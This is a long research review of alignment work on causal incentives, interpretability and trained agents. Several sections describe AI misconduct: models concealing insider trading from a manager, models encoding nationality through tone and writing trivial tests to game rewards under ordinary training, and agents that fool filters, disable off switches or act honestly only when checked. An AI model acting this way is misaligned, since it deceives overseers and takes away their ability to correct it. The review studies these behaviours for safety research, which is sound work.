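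One reply is to allow only linear translations, as most researchers already did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical defence of the theory, notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences have such variables. This is modest support for the restriction, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Linear translations can still mislead. The one in the invented example is linear, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

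A better reply is to test the translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. They agree that generalisation should be central to judging an abstraction. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Passing such a test would still not be conclusive, because the translation in the adding example works on every input.

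The problem of choosing variables has returned in a new form. Total cholesterol failed as a variable because one intervention on it had several possible effects. Here the effects match perfectly, so rejecting the match requires some further reason. Work on this continued in 2026 with *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a method for diagnosing and improving causal abstractions; *Parasite Features*, on abstractions that rely on spurious pathways; and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*.

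### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

One of the main things alignment researchers hope to learn from a system's internal workings is whether it is deceptive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that much of the existing evidence does not support claims about mechanisms. For example, a program could flip one coin to decide whether to announce insider trading and another to decide whether to admit it to the user. It would trade and conceal the fact a quarter of the time, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone.

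Shkolnikov names four mistakes:

- *Deferred commitment* means treating a later answer as evidence of an earlier hidden choice.
- *Selection misattribution* means treating an output as the model's preference when random sampling picked an answer the model had ranked lower.
- *Utility misattribution* means calling a preference for a false answer deceitful without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it.
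- *Emergence misattribution* means crediting the model with a strategy that came from its prompt or its training.

The experiments instructed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so the model could not make a choice that differed between runs. When asked later what it had chosen, the model gave answers spread over all ten options. When the text specified a secret choice, the model assigned that choice about 99.9% of the probability. Apparent changes of mind in such games may therefore occur only because the model had no choice to remember.

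Other results do point to something like deception. In a simulated trading firm, a model that had traded on a secret tip had to report to a manager. It favoured concealment more strongly when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The behavioural definition of deception requires a similar dependence on the listener. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was worded positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was worded negatively.

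A final experiment tested where the strategy comes from. Giving the model a reason to conceal the tip had much less effect than telling it how. Adding the explicit tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

These interventions change the prompt or the sampling, not the activations. They identify facts that influence the model's answer, but not the internal mechanism behind that influence. To find the mechanism, researchers would have to locate the activations that represent what the manager knows and swap them between runs, with all the difficulties that patching involves.

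Shkolnikov also sets a strict test for *agency*, requiring a system to have an objective of its own. The test draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely justifies an action and the reason that caused it. But Davidson's distinction does not require the reason to have originated in the agent. Everything a language model does depends on its training and its prompt, so a test that excludes objectives from those sources may be impossible for any such model to pass. Shkolnikov accepts that deception can do harm without agency.

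### A change of priorities

Some interpretability teams now put more weight on practical uses. The team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, increasingly applies its methods to real models. It has developed techniques for describing their inner workings in plain language, and says these make unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning easier to detect. For one of these, the *natural language autoencoder*, the team trains Claude to put its own internal states into words.

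Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a more explicit change of direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda's team now tests its work on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models. This is close to what Shlegeris had recommended.

Both teams' approaches still need causal tests. A readable translation of a network's activations may describe information that the network never uses, which was the original complaint about probes. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

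## Does removing an incentive remove the influence?

In 2020, Carey and colleagues proposed to stop the recommender from manipulating its users by rewarding it for the clicks a model predicts from the opinions users held before it showed them posts.

With the numbers used earlier, the repaired system scores outrage at 1 click and the subject it predicts the user prefers at 8.4, so it stops showing outrage. The repair removes the instrumental control incentive on users' opinions, but the posts still affect those opinions, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

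### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman, whose planning worlds rely on the same idea, gave an example in which the repair helps. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves on declining a link. The user clicks on a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. A first link to a panda post does worse, at 0.4, but anyone who reads one panda post will click on every later one. The expected numbers of clicks are:

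- Five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
- Five panda posts: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- Five panda posts, if reading them changed nobody's opinion: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

A system that maximises real clicks shows pandas, whereas the repaired system compares 0.97 with 0.66 and shows cats. Holtman describes this as a kind of short-sightedness, because the system does less to change people's minds than maximising clicks would require.

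Holtman did not conclude that users are safe, because if every available post changes opinions, the system will change opinions whichever post it chooses. He therefore prefers to say that cutting a path "suppresses" an incentive. He also noted that the system needs an accurate model of what each user thought beforehand, which is hard to learn from click records because they mix people's original opinions with the effects of earlier posts. Carey and colleagues had suggested either assuming that posts don't affect one another or training the model on users who each saw a single post. Holtman considered the assumption false in practice, and thought the second option would leave so little data that the recommendations might become much worse.

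### The sword and the mace

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the counterfactual oracle, and Rebecca Gorman argued that the repaired system may manipulate people just as before. Their example is an online game that sells weapons, where the company's system chooses each new player's first opponent. The system can pick a stronger player with an expensive weapon, a tactic for which they cite a patent filing. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. A designer would repair the system by rewarding it for the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons, with everything else unchanged.

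Suppose first that the newcomer can buy a longsword for $5 or a flashier sword for $20 that is no better (the prices are invented). Losing to either sword teaches the newcomer that swords are useful, but only losing to the flashy one makes the newcomer rank it above the other. The system has to predict what players would buy if they had learned that swords are useful but still ranked the two equally. It has plenty of data on this, because everyone who lost to a longsword is such a player, and they buy the cheaper sword. It therefore expects $5 whichever sword the opponent carries, and has nothing to gain from choosing the opponent with the flashy one.

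Now replace the flashy sword with a mace, which takes different skills. A newcomer who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one, so the choice of opponent changes the ranking and the skills together:

| Opponent's weapon | Skills learned | Ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | equal | $5 |
| Mace | mace | mace is better | $20 |
| Mace, with the original ranking | mace | equal | never observed |

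The repaired system has to predict the last row, which is not in its data. It may have learned either of two rules that fit all the data. If it learned that players spend $20 when they rank the mace higher, it predicts $5 and the repair works. If it learned that players spend $20 when they know how to use a mace, it predicts $20 and keeps choosing opponents with maces.

The repair worked for the two swords because the players' knowledge was the same whichever opponent they met, so it carried no information about their ranking. In the mace example, the players' knowledge and their ranking can each be inferred from the other. Armstrong and Gorman expect some such overlap in most realistic cases. More data might not help much, since players who have learned to use a mace without coming to prefer it will be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores how well weapons work and buys the mace for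 its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of every player on that artist.

The two rules, like the two earlier models with D, W and U, differ only under an intervention that no policy carries out. The mace example shows that a trained predictor, as well as a modeller, may need causal knowledge. The company could get this knowledge by experiment, for instance by matching newcomers with mace-carrying opponents and then convincing them that the two weapons are equally good. But someone would first have to notice that the data did not cover this case.

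Holtman found the example strange because it leaves out direct effects of the match, such as an opponent stealing all the player's possessions, which the player then has to replace. He pointed out that a designer who worries about skills can hold those at their original value too. Each variable treated this way makes the system worse at selling things, and eventually the company might as well choose opponents at random. This answer works if the designer can list every route by which the system might manipulate people and is willing to lose the sales.

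### A new name and a new concept

The incentives group accepted much of the criticism. It agreed that an agent with no control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. But the group maintained that the concept correctly identifies an agent's instrumental goals. Everitt and colleagues renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in the 2021 paper to make the distinction clear.

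Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than the new name suggested, because a system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The group acknowledged that there might be more to work out.

Armstrong made the stronger argument in this exchange. "Side effect" fairly describes what happens when every available post changes opinions, but it doesn't fit the mace. If the system has learned the second rule, it chooses the mace because of what the match does to the player, and it would stop choosing it if the match had no such effect. The theorem about paths is still correct. Even after the repair, a path leads from the choice of opponent through the player's skills to the predicted purchases, so the graph allows an incentive to control those skills. A designer might see no harm in that incentive, but the skills are a proxy for the ranking, and Carey and colleagues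 had warned about proxies in 2020.

In the 2024 thesis, Carey added a concept that covers side effects as well. An agent has an *impact incentive* on a variable W, relative to some baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π moves W more than a certain distance from where the baseline would have left it:

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c,

where δ measures distance and c is the threshold. The graph allows an impact incentive if the decision has a directed path to W and a directed path to a utility. W does not have to lie between the decision and the utility. In the repaired recommender, the posts affect both the users' opinions and the predicted clicks, so an impact incentive on opinions is possible even though an instrumental control incentive is not. This would happen if the most persuasive videos were also the ones that people already wanted to watch.

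A designer can limit the impact by subtracting a penalty proportional to δ from the agent's utility. But the agent then gains by keeping W close to its baseline, so the penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on W. If the worry is that a recommender will manipulate people, Carey therefore recommends removing the incentive and letting tastes drift, since people may discover new interests. Carey considers a penalty more suitable if the worry is that political content creators will draw users into extremism, because the designer then wants the system to resist the change.

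### Leaving some paths out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the repair into a general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. A person's political beliefs are an example. A *path-specific objective* counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

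E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

which is the expected utility of a if Z developed as it would have done under ā.

In their first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river anyway, for example because the agent sometimes makes random moves, the agent takes the short way. It does not help the person out, because its objective gives it no reason to.

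This is the old distinction in ethics between using someone as a means and harming them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues base their idea of intention on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, and do not cite the moral philosophers who have argued over the distinction.

Designers have three ways to estimate how Z would have developed. They can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how Z normally changes, or freeze Z at its present value. The 2021 repair of the recommender and current-RF optimisation both use freezing. Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.

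The method makes an agent safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing Z are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They relate the need for stability to Armstrong and Gorman's objection and say that the earlier remedies had relied on stability without acknowledging it. Nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable, although a single harmful example can show that it is unstable.

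A second test used a simulated recommender that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the kinds of article they see. At regular intervals, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours systems that make their users predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but let the recommenders compete for users' loyalty.

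Across 100 runs, all three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Changes in loyalty stayed about the same. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations shifted them slightly, and accurate ones shifted them faster because an accurate system shows people the same subject more often. The simulation was designed to be unstable, so continued drift was expected. The result shows that removing the incentive can leave a substantial part of the problem unsolved.

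### Approval in place of foresight

A path-specific objective requires an estimate of what would have happened to the delicate part. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that needs no such estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow, so the system can learn to prepare a trick at one step and profit from it later. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, trains each action only on the reward for that step. To give the system some foresight, an overseer adds a score for how useful the action seems likely to be later on. At each step, the system chooses the action with the highest

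immediate reward + overseer's approval.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

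In the second setting, the same model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's scores fell sharply, which showed that nationality was influencing its decisions. The MONA model's scores hardly changed, and they were about as high as possible without using nationality.

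The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, but the MONA agent did not.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and the approval depended on how well the copy's decision turned out. The trained model soon learned to hint at nationality in a way the frozen copy picked up. A causal influence diagram would have shown this risk as a path from the summary, through the frozen copy's decision, to the approval. Under MONA, the system can also still exploit its reward within a single step or mislead the overseer about an action's merits. And MONA rules out good plans that the overseer cannot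 understand, such as move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol.

Causal diagrams play a small part in this work. In one short section, Farquhar and colleagues compare a diagram of ordinary training with a diagram of MONA. They then prove that the MONA system can have an instrumental control incentive on the current state, reward and approval but not on later states and rewards. The proof takes only a few lines because it applies the path test from *Agent Incentives* and uses the fact that later rewards are not utilities in the MONA diagram. They introduce the diagrams to "formalize this observation", after explaining in words why the method should work. They also thank Everitt for conversations about applying the framework to their work, which suggests that the method came first.

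The connection goes beyond one theorem. Farquhar had also led the work on path-specific objectives, and the MONA paper describes the repaired recommender of 2021 as a special case of its method. But it credits the idea of training on approval to a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, and it takes step-by-step rewards from work on mathematical reasoning. None of its experiments uses a causal diagram.

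Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove that MONA prevents any particular class of tricks. A short-sighted system may take the first step of a trick by accident, because that step earns a high reward by itself. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. In one of their examples, a system that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns –91. They think a system is much less likely to find a harmful plan by accident than by searching for one, which is reasonable, and the experiments support it on a small scale.

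### Comparing worlds that cannot both happen

The quantity U_{a, Z_ā} combines the effects of one action with the state that another action would have produced. Statisticians had objected to this kind of reasoning long before alignment researchers adopted it. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), Philip Dawid, whose diagrams these researchers use, argues that nobody can observe such quantities or test the assumptions behind them, even though a conclusion may depend on those assumptions. Someone deciding whether to take an aspirin needs to know how headaches develop in people who take it and in people who do not, but not how the same person's headache would have compared in the two cases.

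Pearl (2000) replied in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, placing the objection among the "well-meaning crusades" that statisticians have waged against metaphysics. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), posted online, Dawid responds to proposals by Pearl and others for choosing medical treatments and calls their approach "dangerously misguided". In *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2024) compares his approach with that of Thomas Richardson and James Robins, who keep potential outcomes but share his objection to untestable assumptions about them.

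An invented example shows why this matters for a path-specific objective. A site can show calm or alarming posts. Whichever kind it shows, half the users end up with opinion A and half with opinion B. Nobody clicks on calm posts. Half the users click on alarming posts only while they hold A, and the other half only while they hold B. The opinion that makes a user click is that user's trigger, and it is unrelated to the opinion the user holds after seeing alarming posts. How many users would click on alarming posts if they kept the opinions that calm posts would have given them?

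If those opinions are also unrelated to the triggers, the answer is 50%. If calm posts always leave users with the opinion that matches their trigger, it is 100%. Experimenters could not tell these two cases apart by showing either kind of post, or even by setting people's opinions directly, because the results would be the same. They would need to see the same user at the same moment both after calm posts and after alarming ones. Showing one kind and then the other would not be enough, because the first might change how the user reacts to the second.

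Pearl's models usually settle such questions by assuming that the noise terms of different variables are independent. Structural causal influence models share that assumption, which gives 50% here. Richardson and Robins object that no experiment on the variables in the model can test the assumption, and that it lets researchers calculate quantities no randomised experiment could measure. They think it breaks the link between causation and manipulation that Holland's slogan expressed.

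The incentives researchers knew of this criticism. In 2022, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt wrote that experiments cannot determine path-specific effects over more than one time step, and they cited Robins and Richardson for the further assumptions needed. They suggested making those assumptions in simulated environments, where the designer controls the noise. In the thesis, Carey accepts that the criticism applies to impact incentives as well as response incentives and instrumental control incentives, because an impact incentive compares two policies' results under the same noise.

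For impact incentives, Carey suggests comparing the overall distribution of W under the two policies instead of its value in each case. Experiments can measure both distributions, but this comparison can miss large changes. If half the users prefer sport and half prefer politics, a system that reversed everyone's preference would leave the distribution unchanged.

Freezing the delicate part at its present value also avoids comparing worlds. The designer asks what a user would click on if shown these posts while their opinions stayed as they are now, which describes a single world. In practice nobody can hold opinions still, so the designer has to estimate the answer, and Armstrong and Gorman's objection applies again: the data lack a case that could occur. Experiments can supply that case, but they cannot resolve Dawid's objection, which concerns two worlds that cannot occur together. Carey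 mentions a 2022 method by Carroll and colleagues that infers users' hidden opinions from gradual changes in their behaviour, provided certain assumptions about those changes hold.

### What the graph can settle

Carey replies that the graph alone can still rule out an incentive. This is correct for instrumental control incentives. The proof that no path means no incentive holds for every setting of the noise, whether or not the noise terms are independent, so Dawid's objection does not affect it. The designer must still be right about which arrows are missing. That is realistic for a reward function, whose code the designer can read, but harder when a trained model predicts the reward, as the mace example shows.

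The reply does not help anyone who needs to know how strong an incentive is. In Holtman's example, showing pandas got about 1.03 more clicks than showing cats. If people who had read one panda post clicked on later ones with probability 0.8, pandas would get 1.34 clicks and the advantage would shrink to 0.38. If the probability rose only from 0.4 to 0.41, pandas would get 0.67 clicks and an ordinary system would show cats without any repair. The graph is the same in all three cases, so a designer needs data on how much the posts change people to tell the cases apart. Carey suggests that new, more easily tested definitions of the incentives could replace the independence assumptions that such measurements now require.

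## Do trained AI systems fit the diagrams?

An incentive in a diagram will show up in a trained system's behaviour only if the system pursues the utility in that diagram and knows enough about causes to pursue it well. Training does not guarantee either condition, since a system may learn to pursue something that was only correlated with its reward, or learn habits that work during training but fail when something changes. The incentives group studied both assumptions. In its tests, whether a system pursued the utility in the diagram depended on the learning algorithm.

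### Systems that someone can override

People who train a system sometimes override its actions, for example to keep a self-driving car on the road. The system may learn to avoid being overridden. In an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, a system learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines which learning algorithms lead to such resistance.

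Three of the four algorithms they tested keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, they move this estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The algorithms differ in their choice of a′:

- *Q-learning* uses whichever action has the highest estimate in s′.
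- *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the system's own policy picks, even if a supervisor then overrides it.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the system really takes, after any override.

The fourth algorithm, *evolution strategies*, keeps no such estimates. It tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn as if nobody will ever override the system. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action. Evolution strategies account for everything that affects the total reward.

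In Langlois and Everitt's diagrams, the decision is the choice of a policy, and the supervisor's rule for overriding is a variable with an arrow to each action. The system can gain from resisting overrides in two ways. It can change the world, for instance by disabling its off switch, or it can shape its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. The full diagram, which describes evolution strategies, allows incentives for both. For Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, Langlois and Everitt delete the arrows from the rule to the actions, which removes both incentives. For empirical Sarsa, only the incentive to change the world remains.

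They tested these predictions in a small environment of their own. The system chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the other task 10% of the time. Each task has an honest solution and an exploit that scores higher because the reward is flawed. The rewards for the honest solution and the exploit are 0 and 1 in the simulated task, and 2 and 3 in the real one. If the system enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would use the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the system receives a penalty of 3.

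An honest system that chose the real task would earn an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried the exploit everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them, and they averaged 0.9 × (–3) + 0.1 × 1 = –2.6. Empirical Sarsa also used the exploit everywhere but chose the simulation, for an average of 0.6. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, 2.7, which is to behave honestly in the simulation and use the exploit in reality. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs.

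Two more tests used existing grid environments. In one, the system could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random.

| Algorithm | Chosen task | In the simulation | In the real task | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploit | exploit | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit | no | yes |
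| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | real | honest | exploit | yes | no |

The results match the predictions, although some runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated late in the off-switch test, probably because training was unstable. Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning even though it learns from its own policy's choices, which contradicts an earlier guess by Jan Leike and colleagues that this kind of learning explained the difference between algorithms. Ignoring overrides is a disadvantage in the whisky test, where the algorithms that leave the off switch alone also fail to account for losing control of their movements if they drink. Langlois and Everitt still prefer Q-learning and virtual Sarsa in the supervision test, because these algorithms fail in a way that makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

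This is good evidence that a causal diagram can predict what a system will learn. But the diagram has to show the world as the algorithm treats it. A diagram of the real environment, with every arrow in place, would have allowed both kinds of resistance for all four algorithms. The group had hoped that designers could often leave the training algorithm out of the analysis, and here they could not. (*Discovering Agents* later redrew the diagram, because the original could be read as implying that the system sees each override before it acts.)

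### Reward as a goal

The proofs behind these results assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Alex Turner points out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that no real system will do this, since one that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Theorems about what an algorithm learns in the limit therefore don't show that a trained system will seek reward.

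Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its training has never strengthened any computation about pressing the button, so it has no particular reason to press it. If it has come to care about trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that cares about the button.

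That last step resembles current-RF optimisation, the remedy for reward tampering in which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function. If Turner is right, some systems will have this protection even though no designer removed an arrow from the diagram.

Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies the reward. If the robot's goal is always the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about many other things.

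Turner also concludes that reward should not be treated as a utility function at all, because its role is to reinforce some computations over others. The essay grew out of conversations with another researcher, Quintin Pope, and does not draw on the philosophical literature. It does not discuss causal influence diagrams either, but this conclusion applies to any diagram that puts the reward in a utility node. Everitt and colleagues had partly allowed for this problem in 2019 by calling the utility a fiction that is justified if it predicts behaviour. Turner's argument is a reason to expect that this fiction will sometimes predict behaviour badly.

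*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes two ways a system trained on the game CoinRun can fail when the coin is somewhere new. It can die or get stuck because it lacks the ability to play, or it can run skilfully past the coin to the end of the level because it has the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. During training, seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level led to the same behaviour, so a diagram with the coin as the utility fitted the data as well as one with the end of the level as the utility.

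More varied training reduces the problem. The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the trained system ignored it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the system to collect them anywhere. So the utility in the diagram can predict the learned goal well if training has separated it from alternative goals. A designer has to think of those alternatives first, and there may be many for a task more complex than CoinRun.

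By 2025 language models often exploited flaws in their tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. The MONA experiments of that year produced similar behaviour under ordinary training. People call this *reward hacking*, but they also use the term for a system that tampers with the reward signal itself, perhaps by rewriting the code that computes it. Almost all the observed cases are unintended solutions to a task. Tampering with the reward has been rare even when researchers encouraged it. In 2024 Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad behaviour and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of trials.

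Turner counts this as support. Critics reply that the essay's argument covers a narrow class of algorithms, and that language models hack their rewards because reward is what they optimise. Neither the behaviour alone nor a model's written reasoning can show who is right. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the word loosely, repeating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. Turner has since become less confident in the 2022 argument's assumption that a system learns about reward late, after it has formed other goals. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start.

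This evidence doesn't refute the incentive tests. A hack that exploits weak tests follows a path that a designer can draw, from the program through its tests to the reward. The path through the reward function is also open, but an open path means only that an incentive is possible. The evidence counts against treating every open path as a forecast, because anyone who did so would have expected much more tampering than has been seen.

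### What a robust agent has to know

A system can act on an incentive only if it has some grasp of the effects of its actions. The idea that capable agents need a model of their surroundings is old. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". John Wentworth pointed out in 2021 that the theorem is much weaker than its title, and that a regulator that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy it.

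Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved something closer to the slogan. Their result concerns a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility, and it has two main assumptions:

- The task is *unmediated*, meaning that the decision affects the utility directly and not by changing anything else that matters to it. A doctor's diagnosis or a weather forecast can be like this.
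- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. If one choice were always best, an agent could make it without knowing anything.

A *local intervention* changes a variable's value by a rule that depends on no other variable, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing it. A mixture applies different interventions with given probabilities. The theorem is that, for almost all such diagrams, anyone who knew an agent's utility and its optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions could work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the utility.

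The barometer from the start of the report shows how the proof works. A program reads the barometer and decides whether a boat should sail. Sailing is worth 6 in calm weather and –2 in a storm, and staying in port is worth 0, so the boat should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below 75%. If the barometer reads "low", that chance is 82% and the boat should stay in port. If the program learns that someone has pushed the needle to "low", the chance is only 50% and the boat should sail. A program that used only the correlation between the reading and storms would keep the boat in port in both cases.

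The exact probability can be recovered from the program's choices:

1. Tell the program that someone has pushed the needle, and that with probability 1 – q someone has also made a storm certain.
2. The chance of a storm is now 0.5q + (1 – q) = 1 – 0.5q.
3. Raise q from 0 to 1 and watch for the point at which the program switches from staying to sailing. This happens at q = 0.5, where the chance of a storm is 75%.
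4. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the weather can call the unknown probability s and solve 0.5s + 0.5 = 0.75, which gives s = 0.5.
5. Repeat this with the needle pushed to "high". The answer is again 0.5, so the needle does not affect the storm. Setting the air pressure to low and then to high gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the pressure does.

The general proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards, holding all but one variable fixed at each stage. It fails only in finely tuned cases. For example, an agent that maximises the average of an outcome can ignore a variable that changes how widely the outcome varies but not its average.

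Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents whose expected utility is at most δ below the best possible. The recovered probabilities are then approximate. Their errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, the recovered models became less accurate as the agents performed worse. A third theorem gives the converse, that an agent with a correct causal model has enough information to find the best policy after any such change.

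"Robust" here means that the agent does well after interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, without any retraining. The agent does know which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge patients' risks from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

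The theorem does not show that training produces such agents. If the training data can't distinguish two causal graphs, an agent trained on that data can't learn which is correct and will not be robust. Richens and Everitt also assume that a causal model of the environment exists, based on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlations always have a causal explanation. They cite Dennett for their idea of an agent.

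The theorem has two gaps that matter for the study of incentives. First, it covers only unmediated tasks, in which no variable lies between the decision and the utility, but an instrumental control incentive requires such a variable. The theorem therefore excludes the recommender that changes its users' opinions and every other agent that works by changing the world. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to mediated tasks. Second, the proof recovers only a causal Bayesian network, without the functions needed to define response incentives and instrumental control incentives.

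### Prediction without causation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues reply with a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The 2024 result was about one goal in many environments.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. From any state it can eventually reach any other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 – δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's policy alone, one can then calculate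 an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 – P) / ((n – 1)(1 – δ))).

If P = 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals with 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. An agent with only half the best possible chance of success needs to handle goals with 101 steps for the same guarantee. So even an unreliable agent must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The method is to give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways and see which one it pursues. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time. One could ask the agent to make the door open either more than k times in 100 attempts or at most k times. The agent should pursue the first option when k is low and the second when k is high. The switch comes near k = 70, which reveals the probability that the action opens the door.

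Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately, one cannot infer anything about the environment's probabilities from its policy. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

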